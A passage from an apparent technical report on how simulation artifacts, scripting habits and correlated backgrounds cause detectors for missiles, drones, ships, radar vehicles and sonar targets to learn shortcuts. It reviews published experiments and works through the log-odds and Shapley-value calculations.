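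For the uranium containers, the researchers first used empty backgrounds as negative examples. They then made heat maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a model's decision. The maps showed that the models had learned generic features of cylinders, and the models misclassified all kinds of real cylinders as uranium containers. Adding rendered barrels, paint cans and propane tanks to the negative examples sharply reduced false detections, but also reduced correct ones by a smaller amount. The models also often labelled people as uranium containers, because the synthetic images contained no people.

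The equivalent in missile warning would be to train a model only on simulated attacks and empty skies and landscapes. The model could then treat any hot, moving spot as an attack. To prevent this, the peacetime scenes would have to include wildfires, gas flares, aircraft and space launches, rendered with the same code and noise as the missiles. Otherwise, the model could learn to tell missiles from these lookalikes by differences in rendering or noise.

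Gastelum and colleagues also noticed that people often mistook their synthetic images for real ones, yet the models still did worse on real photographs. They attribute this to the models and argue that computer vision researchers should build ones that generalise more like people do. That may be the better long-term answer, but developers of a warning system have to use existing models, and how real an image looks to a person is a poor test of whether it is good training data for those models.

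### Synthetic thermal images of drones

The drone experiments by Liiv and colleagues are closer to missile warning, because they use infrared images of small objects in the air. The researchers made 20,000 synthetic thermal images of drones seen from the ground. A generative image model produced the backgrounds, and 3D software rendered the drones as glowing shapes. They trained several detectors on the synthetic images, on 100 real images, or on the synthetic images followed by the 100 real ones, then tested them on 3,000 real thermal images.

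| Training data | Strict score | Lenient score | Drones found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 synthetic images | 0.463 | 0.880 | 80% |
| 100 real images | 0.698 | 0.972 | 93% |
| Both | 0.713 | 0.976 | 95% |

These results are for the largest version of RF-DETR, the best of the detectors. Both scores are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lenient score counts a detection as correct if the detector's box overlaps the true box by at least half, while the strict score averages over overlap requirements of up to 95 percent.

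A hundred real images were better training data than 20,000 synthetic ones, but the strict score exaggerates the difference because much of it comes from boxes that fit the drones poorly. For a warning system, detecting a missile matters more than outlining it exactly, so the drop from 93 to 80 percent of drones found is the more relevant comparison. Using both kinds of data was only slightly better than using real data alone, and the researchers advise caution about small differences because they did not repeat the training runs.

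They also compared the images directly and found two large differences. The brightness histograms of the real test images were much rougher than those of the synthetic images (0.306 against 0.101 on their measure), as one would expect if the simulator has no automatic gain control. The strength of brightness changes within a drone's outline also varied more than four times as much in real images, because real drones have hot motors and cooler arms, whereas the rendered drones were almost uniform silhouettes. The noise they added after rendering did reproduce the overall texture of real images fairly well.

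Only the uniform silhouettes look like a plausible shortcut. All the synthetic images lacked gain control, so their smooth histograms could not help a detector find the drone within an image. The 100 real training images also suggest this, because they were much better training data even though their histograms, at 0.131, were almost as smooth as the synthetic ones. Their drones, however, had most of the uneven brightness of the drones in the test images. Real and synthetic images also differ in many other ways, and Liiv and colleagues did not test which features their detectors used.

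In one variant, they added nearly 20,000 ordinary colour photographs of birds to the synthetic training images, to teach the detectors what was not a drone. Because all the drones were in synthetic thermal images and all the birds were in photographs, the detectors could have told them apart by the type of image alone. All four sizes of RF-DETR found fewer real drones after this training, and the share found by the largest fell from 80 to 73 percent. Learning this shortcut would cause such a drop, but so would becoming more cautious about flying objects. The strict scores rose, which suggests that the bird photographs also taught the detectors something useful.

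Separating these explanations requires a method that links a property of the simulation to a model's decisions. Carrillo, Pilate and colleagues (2024) propose one for infrared data in *Evaluating the influence of simulation fidelity in infrared sensor modeling*. They combine simulation with explainable AI techniques, such as heat maps, to show how different elements of the environment influence a model's decisions.

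### Ship detectors trained without real infrared images

Simulated training data have produced much better results on ships. Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2020), trained a ship detector for anti-ship missiles without any real infrared images. On real infrared video, 99 percent of its detections were correct (precision), and it found 93 percent of the ships (recall).

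The simulator was crude in several of the ways described above. It produced 972,000 images of ten classes of ship with random surface temperatures, on a flat sea under a uniform sky. During training, the researchers pasted in clouds, waves and coastlines from ordinary photographs, and added blur and a fixed noise pattern. The detector did not fail, so artifacts do not always ruin performance.

The good result also depended on 8,343 real photographs of ships from the internet, which the researchers altered to resemble infrared images and added to the training data. With these photographs, the detector's best F-score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) was 0.96. Without them it was 0.42, even though precision was above 98 percent and recall above 92 percent on the simulated images used for training. The researchers also used real infrared recordings to guide their choice of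 ship temperatures, and made those recordings with the same model of camera that they used for the test.

The ship photographs altered to look like infrared had randomly varied brightness and contrast, which seems to have mattered more than their photographic texture. Because the other ships were simulated and the clutter came from photographs, the detector could have learned to treat anything with photographic texture as background. Photographs of ships would break that rule, but adding the same photographs unaltered raised the F-score only to 0.50, so the rule was probably not the main problem.

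The test was also narrow, using a single video of one frigate leaving harbour. The video was 940 frames long, according to Westlake's doctoral thesis, *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (2021). Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than images of 940 different ships would. The buildings behind the ship and the rocky shore in front did at least make the video a difficult test.

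The thesis reports further experiments on the same video, with different training settings. When trained only on ships against a flat sea and sky, the detector had an F-score of 0.198. All its detections were correct, but it found the ship in only 11 percent of frames. A warning model with the same fault would raise no false alarms but would miss most attacks. When clouds, waves and coastlines were pasted into the training images, the detector found the ship in 69 percent of frames and the F-score rose to 0.818. The earlier paper's F-score was only 0.42, which shows how much such results can depend on the details of training.

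The detector's F-score on the real video peaked after 12 rounds of training on the simulated images and had fallen to 0.667 by round 20. Westlake calls this overfitting and associates it with "spurious features" specific to the synthetic data. Developers without any real video could not have known to stop at round 12.

Adding the photographs of ships made the decline much smaller, and the best version reached 0.945. For that result, Westlake adjusted the photographs to match the test video's average brightness and contrast, and took the best score on that video from any round of training. Developers would not have the information needed for either choice before a first real attack, so they would probably get a lower score.

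### Why a target a few pixels wide may be harder

A detector can recognise a frigate by the arrangement of its hull, mast and funnels, even if the simulated blur and noise are slightly wrong. The drones in the test by Liiv and colleagues were smaller, but still typically 43 pixels across. A plume seen from a distant satellite may cover only three by three pixels, so the detector has to rely on its brightness, how its light spreads into neighbouring pixels, the balance between wavelength bands, and how all of these change over time.

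A simulator's settings for blur, atmosphere and noise determine these properties. In a picture of a ship, the model can learn from the ship's shape as well as from an artifact, but a distant plume gives it no separate shape to learn from, and the signature is in the same few pixel values as the artifact.

A small target does offer some protection, because an artifact has fewer pixels to appear in. In the noise example, nine pixels in one frame were barely enough to tell a pasted plume from a glint. But the protection disappears once the model sees many frames, and a warning model needs many frames to follow a missile's motion. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of target size, so the reason to expect more trouble with small targets is based on how images form, not on measurements.

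### Whether more realism helps

Improving the simulator is sometimes the right response to these artifacts. Engineers can measure a sensor's noise, blur and faulty pixels without recording a missile, using laboratory tests or images of ordinary terrain. In *Generating synthetic IR imagery to train modern deep learning detection and recognition*, Perez, Vanstone and colleagues (2023) made synthetic infrared images with a sensor model based on measurements, and chose targets and backgrounds to suit the thermal conditions in which the real images had been recorded. Simplifications in the simulated plume are harder to correct, especially for missiles that no foreign sensor has observed.

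But a more realistic simulator can also produce a worse model if only one class becomes more realistic. Suppose a team's simulator adds both plumes and glints after the noise, so a model can't use fluctuation to tell the classes apart. If the team then adds the glints before the noise but leaves the plumes as they were, the peacetime scenes become more realistic, but the model can now identify every simulated attack by the plume's lack of fluctuation. The same could happen if specialists refined the plume for years while the fires and clouds stayed crude.

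Varied rendering has often helped more than accurate rendering. The best kitchen detector was trained on scenes made without regard for consistent lighting, and the clouds and coastlines that quadrupled Westlake's F-score came from visible-light photographs with roughly guessed infrared brightness. Exaggerated distortions also helped the Captcha networks of Le and colleagues. For a plume, the equivalent would be to randomise the edge sharpness, blur shape and noise level in each scene, using the same ranges for both classes.

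Randomising a property can also remove useful information, because the model learns to ignore that property. If real plumes flicker in a way that fires do not, a simulator that assigns flicker at random to both removes a real clue along with the false one. Developers therefore have to decide which properties come from the missile and which from the simulator, and they may not know this for a missile that no one has recorded.

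## Habits in how scenarios are scripted

Each simulated scene follows a script that sets when and where a missile launches, how it moves, how many other missiles there are, and what weather and ground are in view. Programmers tend to reuse convenient settings, such as a constant speed, a fixed start time or one missile per scene. These patterns would remain even if the simulator reproduced every plume and all the noise perfectly.

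A scripting convention, like any other artifact, can reveal the label only if its trace in the data is more common in one class than in the other.

### How a script can give away the label

The scripted date and time of a scene affect its lighting and ground temperature, which a model can use to tell attacks from peacetime scenes. If a programmer sets every attack at noon on one day in June but spreads the peacetime scenes over a whole year, shadows, sun glints and the warmth of the ground will differ between the classes, and the model can separate them without finding a plume. Similarly, if every simulated launch starts in frame 10 of a clip, the model can learn to look for a change at that point and may miss a launch that starts in frame 25.

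If the attack scripts use only six launch points while the peacetime scenes cover the whole globe, a model can learn to identify attacks by the coastlines and mountains around those points instead of by the missile's signature. It can also learn to separate the two classes by background if developers take the backgrounds for each from different image collections, even if both collections are realistic.

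Motion is harder to judge, because it is part of a missile's signature and a good model should use it. A real missile speeds up while its engines burn, but a simple script may move a simulated missile the same distance in every frame. A model trained on such tracks may reject a real missile.

A model can rely on the number of missiles in a scene instead of their signatures. In an invented example, every simulated attack contains 20 missiles, and each adds 1 unit to the scene's total brightness. Without missiles, the total varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3. A model that raises an alarm when the total exceeds 10 would catch 99.96 percent of simulated attacks and raise false alarms in 0.04 percent of peacetime scenes. It would do this without locating any plumes. It would detect an attack with five missiles only about 5 percent of the time, and an attack with one missile about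 0.1 percent of the time.

Clear sky is a convenient default for attack scenes, but using it too often can teach a detector to treat cloud as evidence of peace. In the worked example in "Why training favours an artifact over the signature", the signature measurement s averages 0 in peacetime and 2 in an attack. Suppose that 60 percent of peacetime scenes are cloudy but only 2 percent of simulated attacks are. Cloud is then 30 times as common in peacetime, so it lowers the log-odds of an attack by ln 30, or 3.4. Clear sky is 2.45 times as common in attacks, so it raises the log-odds by 0.9. The best detector for the simulated data adds these amounts to the signature's 2s − 2. It therefore raises an alarm when s is above 0.55 in clear weather, but only when s is above 2.70 under cloud.

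| Share of scenes that raise an alarm | Signature and weather | Signature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | 91% | 84% |
| Peacetime scenes | 12% | 16% |
| Real attacks, 60 percent of them under cloud | 52% | 84% |
| Real attacks under cloud | 24% | 84% |

The detector that uses the weather scores better on both simulated measures but does much worse on real attacks. The example assumes that cloud doesn't dim the plume, so the whole loss comes from the link between weather and label.

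No single habit has to be this strong. If five independent habits are each three times as common in attack scenes as in peacetime scenes, seeing all five multiplies the odds of an attack by 243. In the same example, the signature of a typical attack multiplies the odds by about 7.

### Moving points in simulated satellite images

Sinn's 2019 master's thesis, *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks*, documents its scripts in unusual detail. Sinn wrote it at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, where ASSET originated, and used ASSET to train networks to find moving objects too small to show any shape. The objects were generic points of light, not specifically missiles.

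Sinn began with a deliberately easy problem. From 6,000 simulated scenarios, he kept the 2,786 in which one object stayed in view for all 16 frames, each 32 by 32 pixels. All the scenarios had the same background image and nominal weather, and the objects followed straight or slightly curved paths at a constant speed of about 1.21 pixels per frame.

Sinn trained a network on 2,228 scenarios to process all 16 frames together and give the object's position in each, then tested it on the other 558 scenarios. Its median error (horizontal plus vertical) was 0.31 pixels, compared with 9.95 for always answering with the centre pixel, so the network had clearly learned to follow the objects. But the centre pixel is a weak baseline, because it doesn't use anything else that the script fixes.

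Because the object's speed is constant, two accurate positions determine a whole straight track, so a network could place the object correctly in all 16 frames after detecting it in only a few. Sinn's selection of scenarios also helps, because it makes an object's starting position informative about its direction. An object covers about 18 pixels in 16 frames, so one heading straight to the right stays in view only if it starts in the leftmost 14 columns.

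With only one background, the network could also memorise the picture and report whatever differed from it. Sinn points out that a sensor watching a fixed area would have a similar view every time, but a passing cloud would also differ from the memorised picture. Every scenario contained an object, so the network never had to determine whether one was present. It would return 16 positions even for an empty scene, so this experiment has no false-alarm rate.

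A second network learned to predict an object's next position from the previous five. When it supplied the positions for the last six frames, the median error rose to 0.45 pixels. Constant speed makes such predictions easy. If an object's speed increased by 0.1 pixels per frame at every frame, repeating its last step six times would miss its final position by 2.1 pixels.

Sinn then relaxed several of these conventions. Each new scenario had 32 frames and its own background, cropped at random from the original image, with a random time of day, date, temperature and satellite longitude. The number of objects varied, and they could enter and leave the view. Each object started with a random direction, speed and acceleration, but never turned or slowed down. The weather stayed nominal.

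This time, the networks had to label every pixel as object or background. Sinn scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a network finds most object pixels and flags few background pixels. It runs from 0 to 1 but differs from the AUC defined earlier. Random guessing scores about the share of pixels that belong to objects, which the last column shows.

| Scenarios (signal-to-noise ratio) | Frames the network saw together | Score | Random guessing |
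|---|---|---|---|
| 500, up to ten objects (20) | 1 | 0.553 | 0.065 |
| 500, up to ten objects (20) | 32 | 0.900 | 0.065 |
| 500, up to ten objects (10) | 32 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| 3,000, up to five objects (20) | 32 | 0.878 | 0.017 |
| 600, up to five objects (20) | 32 | 0.027 | 0.017 |

The thesis's two best scores, 90 and 88 percent, are areas under the curve, although its abstract calls them "pixel prediction accuracy". Actual accuracy would mean little here, since another network in the same series reached 93.5 percent by labelling essentially every pixel as background.

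Using all 32 frames raised the score from 0.553 to 0.900, so the better network used information from several frames. It may have followed the objects' motion or averaged out the noise. Sinn describes no moving clutter, such as drifting cloud, so treating anything that moves as an object would also have done well.

The varied backgrounds removed the simplest form of memorisation but probably not all of it. The 3,000 crops contain about 3 million pixels in total, so unless the original image was at least that large, many crops overlap. The networks would then have seen parts of the test backgrounds during training. Sinn assigned backgrounds at random, so they should not have indicated whether a scenario contained an object. The 500 scenarios without any object are the closest the thesis comes to peacetime scenes, but Sinn did not report false alarms on them separately.

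Sinn did not test whether the networks took any of these shortcuts, and the scores do not show whether they did. Separately, the score fell almost to the level of guessing when he halved the signal-to-noise ratio to 10, and he expected objects in real video to have ratios below 5. He did not try to tune the network for the fainter objects, and he left a comparison on real video to future work.

### A missile detector trained on five scripted scenes

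One detector for much smaller missiles relies on a data set built from very few scripted scenarios. *Passive Missile Detection System for Aerial Platform* (Nasir, 2022), a master's thesis from Islamabad, presents software designed to warn aircraft of heat-seeking missiles. The software uses ultraviolet light with wavelengths between about 240 and 280 nanometres. Ozone keeps sunlight in this range from reaching the lower atmosphere, so a missile's plume stands out against a dark background.

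Nasir had no suitable camera and could not fire missiles to collect data, so she created five scenes in the 3D program Blender:

- a missile flying away from the camera
- a missile approaching the aircraft from behind
- an aircraft passing over power lines, which give off ultraviolet light through electrical discharge
- a missile that seems to follow two aircraft and then turns towards the other one
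- a missile chasing an aircraft that flies in a different direction

The scenes supplied about 1,500 frames, 60 percent for training and 40 percent for validation. YOLOv5, a standard object detector, learned to find three classes: plumes, ring-shaped plumes and discharges from power lines. A plume looks like a ring when the missile's body hides its centre. Precision and recall reached 85 to 90 percent.

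Nasir describes the training/test split as a share of frames, not of scenes. If she divided the frames at random, nearly identical frames from the same scene would appear in both the training and test sets, and the detector could score well by memorizing the five scenes. Sinn avoided this particular problem by assigning whole scenarios to training or testing. Nasir's electrical-discharge class also comes from only one of the five scripted scenes, so anything else peculiar to that scene would predict the class just as well.

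A separate, hand-written rule classifies a missile as approaching if the plume's area has grown after ten frames. This rule also depends on the script, in which the motor keeps burning and the plume grows throughout the approach. A real missile's motor could burn out on the way, and its plume would then shrink and disappear while the missile was still approaching.

Nasir did not test the system on real recordings. Aurooj and Liaquat (2024) later published a data set of 1,669 training and 481 validation images in *Simulated Solar Blind UV signatures of missile*, and warned that real sensor images may differ. In the abstract of their preprint *YOLOv5-based Passive Missile Detection using simulated Solar Blind Ultraviolet Signatures*, Nasir, Liaquat and colleagues (2024) also claim success only on simulated signatures. The detector may have learned what plumes look like, but no published result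 shows that it works outside the simulation.

### Radar images in which the background goes with the vehicle

Neither Sinn nor Nasir tested what the networks relied on. Radar researchers have tested this with MSTAR, a public set of images of real military vehicles that US defence researchers collected in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed picture. Networks usually have to tell ten types of vehicle apart. More than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the best accuracies are near 99 percent.

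The MSTAR images are measured, not simulated, but the researchers who collected them often recorded all the images of one vehicle type against the same background. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the ground is flat grassland throughout, but that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echoes. The standard training and test images show similar ground from viewing angles only two degrees apart, so the link between vehicle and background holds in both sets, as a scenario convention would in simulated training and test scenes.

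*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, lists the correlated backgrounds among MSTAR's major deficiencies. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the backgrounds alone, without the vehicles or their shadows. The network identified the correct vehicle type more than 40 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing among the ten types.

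That experiment shows that the background contains usable information, but a network trained on images that include the vehicle might not use it. To test this, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on complete images and then blacked out parts of the test images (*Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*).

| Visible parts of the image | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and background | 98% |
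| Vehicle and background | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and background | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Background only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the background reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The effect varied greatly between vehicles. From the background alone, the network recognised 70 percent of images of one armoured personnel carrier, the BTR-70, but none of a T-72 tank. It also recognised 97 percent of images of a ZIL truck, though Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to this label when its confidence is low.

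### Measuring the background's share

The parts of an image work together, so the effect of hiding one depends on which others are visible. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players, deals with this by averaging over all the combinations. For part i of an image with n parts, it is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the network's result when only the parts in S are visible. This is equivalent to revealing the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging the improvement each part brings.

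The accuracies from Belloni and colleagues are enough to work through an example. Assume that a completely black image gives 10 percent correct answers, the level of guessing. Three parts can appear in six orders, and the background brings these improvements:

| When the background appears | Number of orders | Accuracy before and after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10% → 23% | 13 points |
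| After the vehicle only | 1 | 34% → 65% | 31 points |
| After the shadow only | 1 | 16% → 27% | 11 points |
| Last | 2 | 33% → 98% | 65 points |

The background's average contribution over the six orders is (2×13 + 31 + 11 + 2×65)/6 = 33 points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow, and the three add up to the 88-point improvement from 10 to 98 percent. The background therefore accounts for 37.5 percent of that improvement.

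Li and colleagues made this kind of measurement on eight networks. They used each network's score for the correct vehicle instead of its accuracy, and replaced hidden parts with faint noise instead of black. The background's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. Four of the eight networks are shown here.

| Network | Background | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
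| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

Of the eight networks, ConvNeXtTiny had the highest test accuracy on MSTAR and relied most on the background.

Part of the cause was that the ratio of a vehicle's average brightness to its background's differed between vehicle types, in the same way in the training and test images. When the researchers rescaled the backgrounds so that this ratio varied randomly over the same narrow range for every type, the background's share fell. The larger networks still used the background, however, apparently through its texture, which the rescaling had not changed. Removing one scenario convention from a simulator could likewise leave a network with others to use.

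These shares may overstate how much the models rely on the shortcut. Belloni and colleagues point out that radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground around it, so some pixels outside the vehicle's outline contain real information about its shape. The outlines also come from 3D models and do not always match the images. Blacked-out areas look unlike anything in the training data, which may itself cause part of the loss in accuracy.

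### Replacing the background

Peng and colleagues avoided the black areas by placing the vehicles on real backgrounds that the same sensor had recorded elsewhere. Six networks that had scored between 96 and 98 percent on the original images then scored between 23 and 50 percent. Making the original background 3 decibels brighter or darker lowered their scores by between 24 and 73 percentage points.

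The researchers then trained the networks on each image together with a copy whose background was blank or random noise, adding a penalty that pushed each network to represent both versions the same way. On the real replacement backgrounds, these networks lost fewer than 5 points, and the background's share of their scores fell below 10 percent. Their accuracy on the original images fell by at most 1.3 points. Three of the networks still lost between 17 and 22 points when the background was brighter.

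This is the strongest evidence that networks depend on a habit in the data, but replacing the background leaves a seam around each vehicle, like the edge of a pasted plume, which could explain some of the original drop in performance. The improved networks were also trained on images with seams, so they may have learned to tolerate seams as well as to ignore the background. The network that Zhou and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone also supports the main conclusion, because it could not have reached 40 percent unless the backgrounds were informative.

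### Centred vehicles and a doubtful comparison

MSTAR has other regularities besides its backgrounds. In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, a symposium paper presented as work in progress, Milligan (2026) points out that each image also has a fixed size, little clutter and exactly one vehicle, near the centre. The equivalent in a simulator would be one missile per scene, always in the middle of the frame. Milligan argues that a network can rely on such regularities instead of learning what the vehicles look like, and recommends MSTAR for developing models but not for judging whether they are ready for use.

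The argument is reasonable, but the paper's main experiment does not support it well. Milligan reports that a network's accuracy fell from 93 percent on MSTAR to 41 percent on ATRNet-STAR, a newer data set with off-centre and rotated vehicles. The MSTAR result covers seven classes, while the ATRNet-STAR result covers ten, including four that are not among the seven. A network trained on only those seven could not have identified the other four.

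It is also unclear which images the second test used. The paper credits ATRNet-STAR to a US Air Force report from 2020, but the data set that Liu and colleagues published under this name in 2025 comes from China's National University of Defense Technology. That data set contains 40 types of vehicle, mostly civilian, whereas the second test used the ten MSTAR classes. *SAR-GTR* (2025) describes an official test setting that combines the new data set with MSTAR, and this may explain the mismatch. Until Milligan clarifies which images were used, the drop to 41 percent is weak evidence about off-centre vehicles.

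Other results offer better support. Liu and colleagues tested 15 methods on their data set and found that methods that did well on earlier data performed poorly when the viewing angle and scene changed. Belloni and colleagues found that training a network on randomly shifted MSTAR images instead of the original, centred ones raised accuracy from 95.5 to 98.2 percent. The network trained on centred images seemed to rely more on the background for several vehicles.

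### How far the radar results carry over

The shares measured on MSTAR do not predict those for a warning model, because telling ten vehicles apart is a different task from deciding whether a scene contains a missile. The mechanism should still carry over, since it only requires the background to correlate with the label in both training and test data. It could even be stronger for a distant plume, which is far smaller in the image than MSTAR's vehicles, which are about 20 to 30 pixels long.

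Simulated data can also repeat limits in how real data was collected. The 2020 survey warns that the SAMPLE data set, which pairs measured and simulated images of MSTAR vehicles, may have the same limited backgrounds. A missile simulator that draws its backgrounds from a few archived recordings could have this problem too.

Simulator developers can break the link more easily than the MSTAR team, which would have had to move its vehicles and fly the radar again. They can draw the time, place and weather for both classes from the same ranges, or render each background once with missiles and once without. The motion and number of missiles can't be matched this way, because a scene without missiles has neither. Peacetime scenes would instead need other moving objects in varying numbers, and the missiles would need more varied tracks. Experiments can partly answer how much variety a detector needs,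 and the Dutch research organisation TNO has studied this by reducing the variation in simulated vehicle images (see "Tests that use real launches").

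## When only the attacks are simulated

Developers can match the scripts of attack and peacetime scenes only if they simulate both. They may still prefer to simulate only the attacks and use real peacetime scenes, because a satellite that takes one scene every ten seconds records about 3 million a year. Real recordings also contain the faulty pixels and odd clouds that a simulator tends to leave out. A particle-physics challenge based on the LHCb experiment combined simulated and real data in a similar way (see "Tests that use real launches").

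When only the attack scenes come from a simulator, every simulator artifact becomes a cue for an attack, even if the programmers treated missiles the same as everything else.

### What the classifier learns

Let p_sim(x|attack) be the probability that the simulator produces scene x when its script calls for an attack, and p_real(x|peacetime) the probability that the sensor records x in peacetime. With equal numbers of scenes in the two classes, a perfectly trained classifier gives x these log-odds of being an attack:

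log [ p_sim(x|attack) / p_real(x|peacetime) ]

The correct log-odds would have p_real(x|attack), the probability of x in a real attack, on top. Multiplying the fraction above and below by p_real(x|attack) and splitting the logarithm gives

log [ p_real(x|attack) / p_real(x|peacetime) ] + log [ p_sim(x|attack) / p_real(x|attack) ]

The left-hand part, the real evidence, measures how much more common a scene like x is in real attacks than in peacetime. The right-hand part, the simulator term, measures how much more common it is in simulated attacks than in real ones. The simulator term doesn't involve peacetime, so it has no bearing on whether an attack is under way.

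The simulator term is zero for scenes that the simulator produces exactly as often as real attacks would. It is positive for scenes that the simulator produces too often, such as plumes with sharp edges, and negative for scenes that it produces too rarely. Its average over real attacks is

−D_KL( p_real(x|attack) ‖ p_sim(x|attack) )

where D_KL is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as before. A divergence is never negative, so the simulator term lowers the scores of real attacks on average, unless the simulator is perfect. By the same reasoning it raises the scores of simulated attacks. In the two-feature example in "Why training favours an artifact over the signature", it equals 4a − 8, which averages −8 in real attacks and +8 in simulated ones.

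If the simulator never produces anything like x, the simulator term is minus infinity, and even a very bright plume can't offset it. A real network can't output minus infinity, but training pushes it in that direction. If the simulator never produces dead pixels, for example, the model learns to treat them as evidence of peacetime.

### An artifact that no real scene contains

An invented example shows how this looks to a developer. Take the signature strength s from the two-feature example, and suppose that an artifact appears in a share q of simulated attacks but never in a real scene. A training scene with the artifact is then certainly an attack. A scene without it has log-odds of

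2s − 2 + ln(1 − q)

Every real scene lacks the artifact, so the classifier lowers the log-odds of every real scene by the same amount.

| Simulated attacks with the artifact | Change in log-odds of real scenes | Simulated attacks flagged | Peacetime scenes flagged | Real attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 90% | −2.3 | 94% | 1.6% | 44% |
| 99% | −4.6 | 99.1% | 0.05% | 10% |
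| 99.9% | −6.9 | 99.9% | under 0.001% | 0.7% |

A stronger artifact makes the model look better on both measures the developer can check, which are the detection rate on simulated attacks and the false-alarm rate on real recordings. The false-alarm rate is particularly misleading because it is correct and comes from real data.

Some of this damage is reversible. Lowering the scores of all real scenes by the same amount doesn't change their order, so the AUC on those scenes stays at 0.92 in every row. The developers can set the threshold so that 1 percent of real peacetime scenes raise an alarm, which doesn't require data from a real attack. The model then detects 37 percent of real attacks in every row, as many as the signature alone would allow.

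But a new threshold works only if the model has learned the missile signature. In the last row, the model needs the signature to detect only one simulated attack in a thousand, and if every simulated attack contained the artifact, the model wouldn't need the signature at all. A new threshold also can't fix the problem if real scenes resemble the artifact to varying degrees, because this also changes how the model ranks them.

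### Simulating peacetime as well

When the same simulator produces both classes, the learned log-odds are the real evidence plus

log [ p_sim(x|attack) / p_real(x|attack) ] − log [ p_sim(x|peacetime) / p_real(x|peacetime) ]

An artifact that affects both classes equally changes both logarithms by the same amount, so it cancels out. Only artifacts that differ between the classes remain, such as plumes pasted in after the noise is added or attacks that always happen in clear weather. But the model now learns what peacetime looks like from simulated clutter, so it may raise false alarms over real clutter that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

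A compromise would be to add simulated peacetime scenes to the real ones, but this only slightly reduces the artifact's effect. Suppose 99 percent of simulated scenes contain the artifact and half the peacetime scenes are simulated. Almost every scene without the artifact is still from peacetime, so the model's log-odds of an attack in a real scene fall by 3.9 instead of 4.6, and it detects 17 percent of real attacks instead of 10. The greater benefit is that the model has to use the signature to tell simulated attacks from simulated peacetime. Developers then have a better chance of recovering the lost detections by setting the threshold on real recordings.

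### Measuring the simulator term

The simulator term is the log-odds for the simpler task of telling simulated targets from real ones. Sonar researchers have used this task to measure how good a simulator is. Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, call the differences between simulated and measured images the distribution gap. If there were no gap, a network could only guess which images were simulated.

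Park, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of modeling and simulation in data-starved scenarios*, tried this with sonar images of lobster traps, of which they had many recordings. They made the simulation deliberately imperfect by adding background noise, errors in the speed of sound, unsteady sensor motion and dents of up to 2 centimetres in the traps' wire. The dents were among the most important changes because, in one representation of the data, a pristine trap produces sharp, isolated streaks and a used one smeared streaks.

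They then trained three networks on 650 measured and 231 simulated traps. The networks became worse at telling new examples apart as the images became coarser, so many of the reliable differences were in fine detail. Covering the seabed around the trap with random noise also made the task harder, but covering the trap made it harder still, so most of the difference was in the trap itself.

In a further experiment, the researchers used the design described above to train networks to tell lobster traps from other objects on the seabed. All the other objects, more than 280,000, came from real recordings. The training set always had 400 traps, but the share that were simulated ranged from none to all. The researchers tested the networks on 345 measured traps and on other objects from a site that the training set did not include.

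Networks trained only on measured traps always did best, generally by a larger margin for networks with greater capacity. High-capacity networks generally did better when trained on a few measured traps alone than on the same traps plus simulated ones. Simulated traps tended to help smaller networks only when there were very few measured ones, such as none or four.

This fits the decomposition, since a larger network can represent the simulator term in more detail. But the comparison favours the measured traps, because about 85 percent of them came from one site, and the training and test traps resembled each other in ways unrelated to the simulator. Coarsening the images would also be hard to use as a remedy in missile warning. Park and colleagues averaged blocks of up to ten by ten pixels, which would blend a plume of only three by three pixels into its background.

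### Inserting simulated targets into real backgrounds

Developers can limit the simulator's influence by simulating only the missile and adding it to a real recording. Let t be the pixels that the missile affects and b the rest of the scene. If the attack scenes use the same backgrounds as the peacetime scenes, the learned log-odds become

log [ p_sim(t|b, attack) / p_real(t|b, peacetime) ]

A model can no longer use the background alone to tell the classes apart, because dead pixels, coastlines and realistic noise away from the simulated attack are equally common in both.

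The model can still learn artifacts in the simulated plume, including its texture, edge and noise. Insertion can also leave out a real plume's effects on the rest of the image, such as the light that a bright plume may cast on nearby cloud. Files can reveal the label too, for example if the software compresses an image again after inserting a missile. Running the peacetime recordings through the same software with a plume of zero brightness would remove that cue.

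### The TNO sonar experiment

*On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this method at the Dutch research organisation TNO. TNO's sonar uses sound below 30 kilohertz to search for objects buried in the beds of harbours and other inshore waters. The targets were two dummy bombs, one a water-filled aluminium cylinder a metre long with internal structure and the other a solid aluminium cylinder 60 centimetres long.

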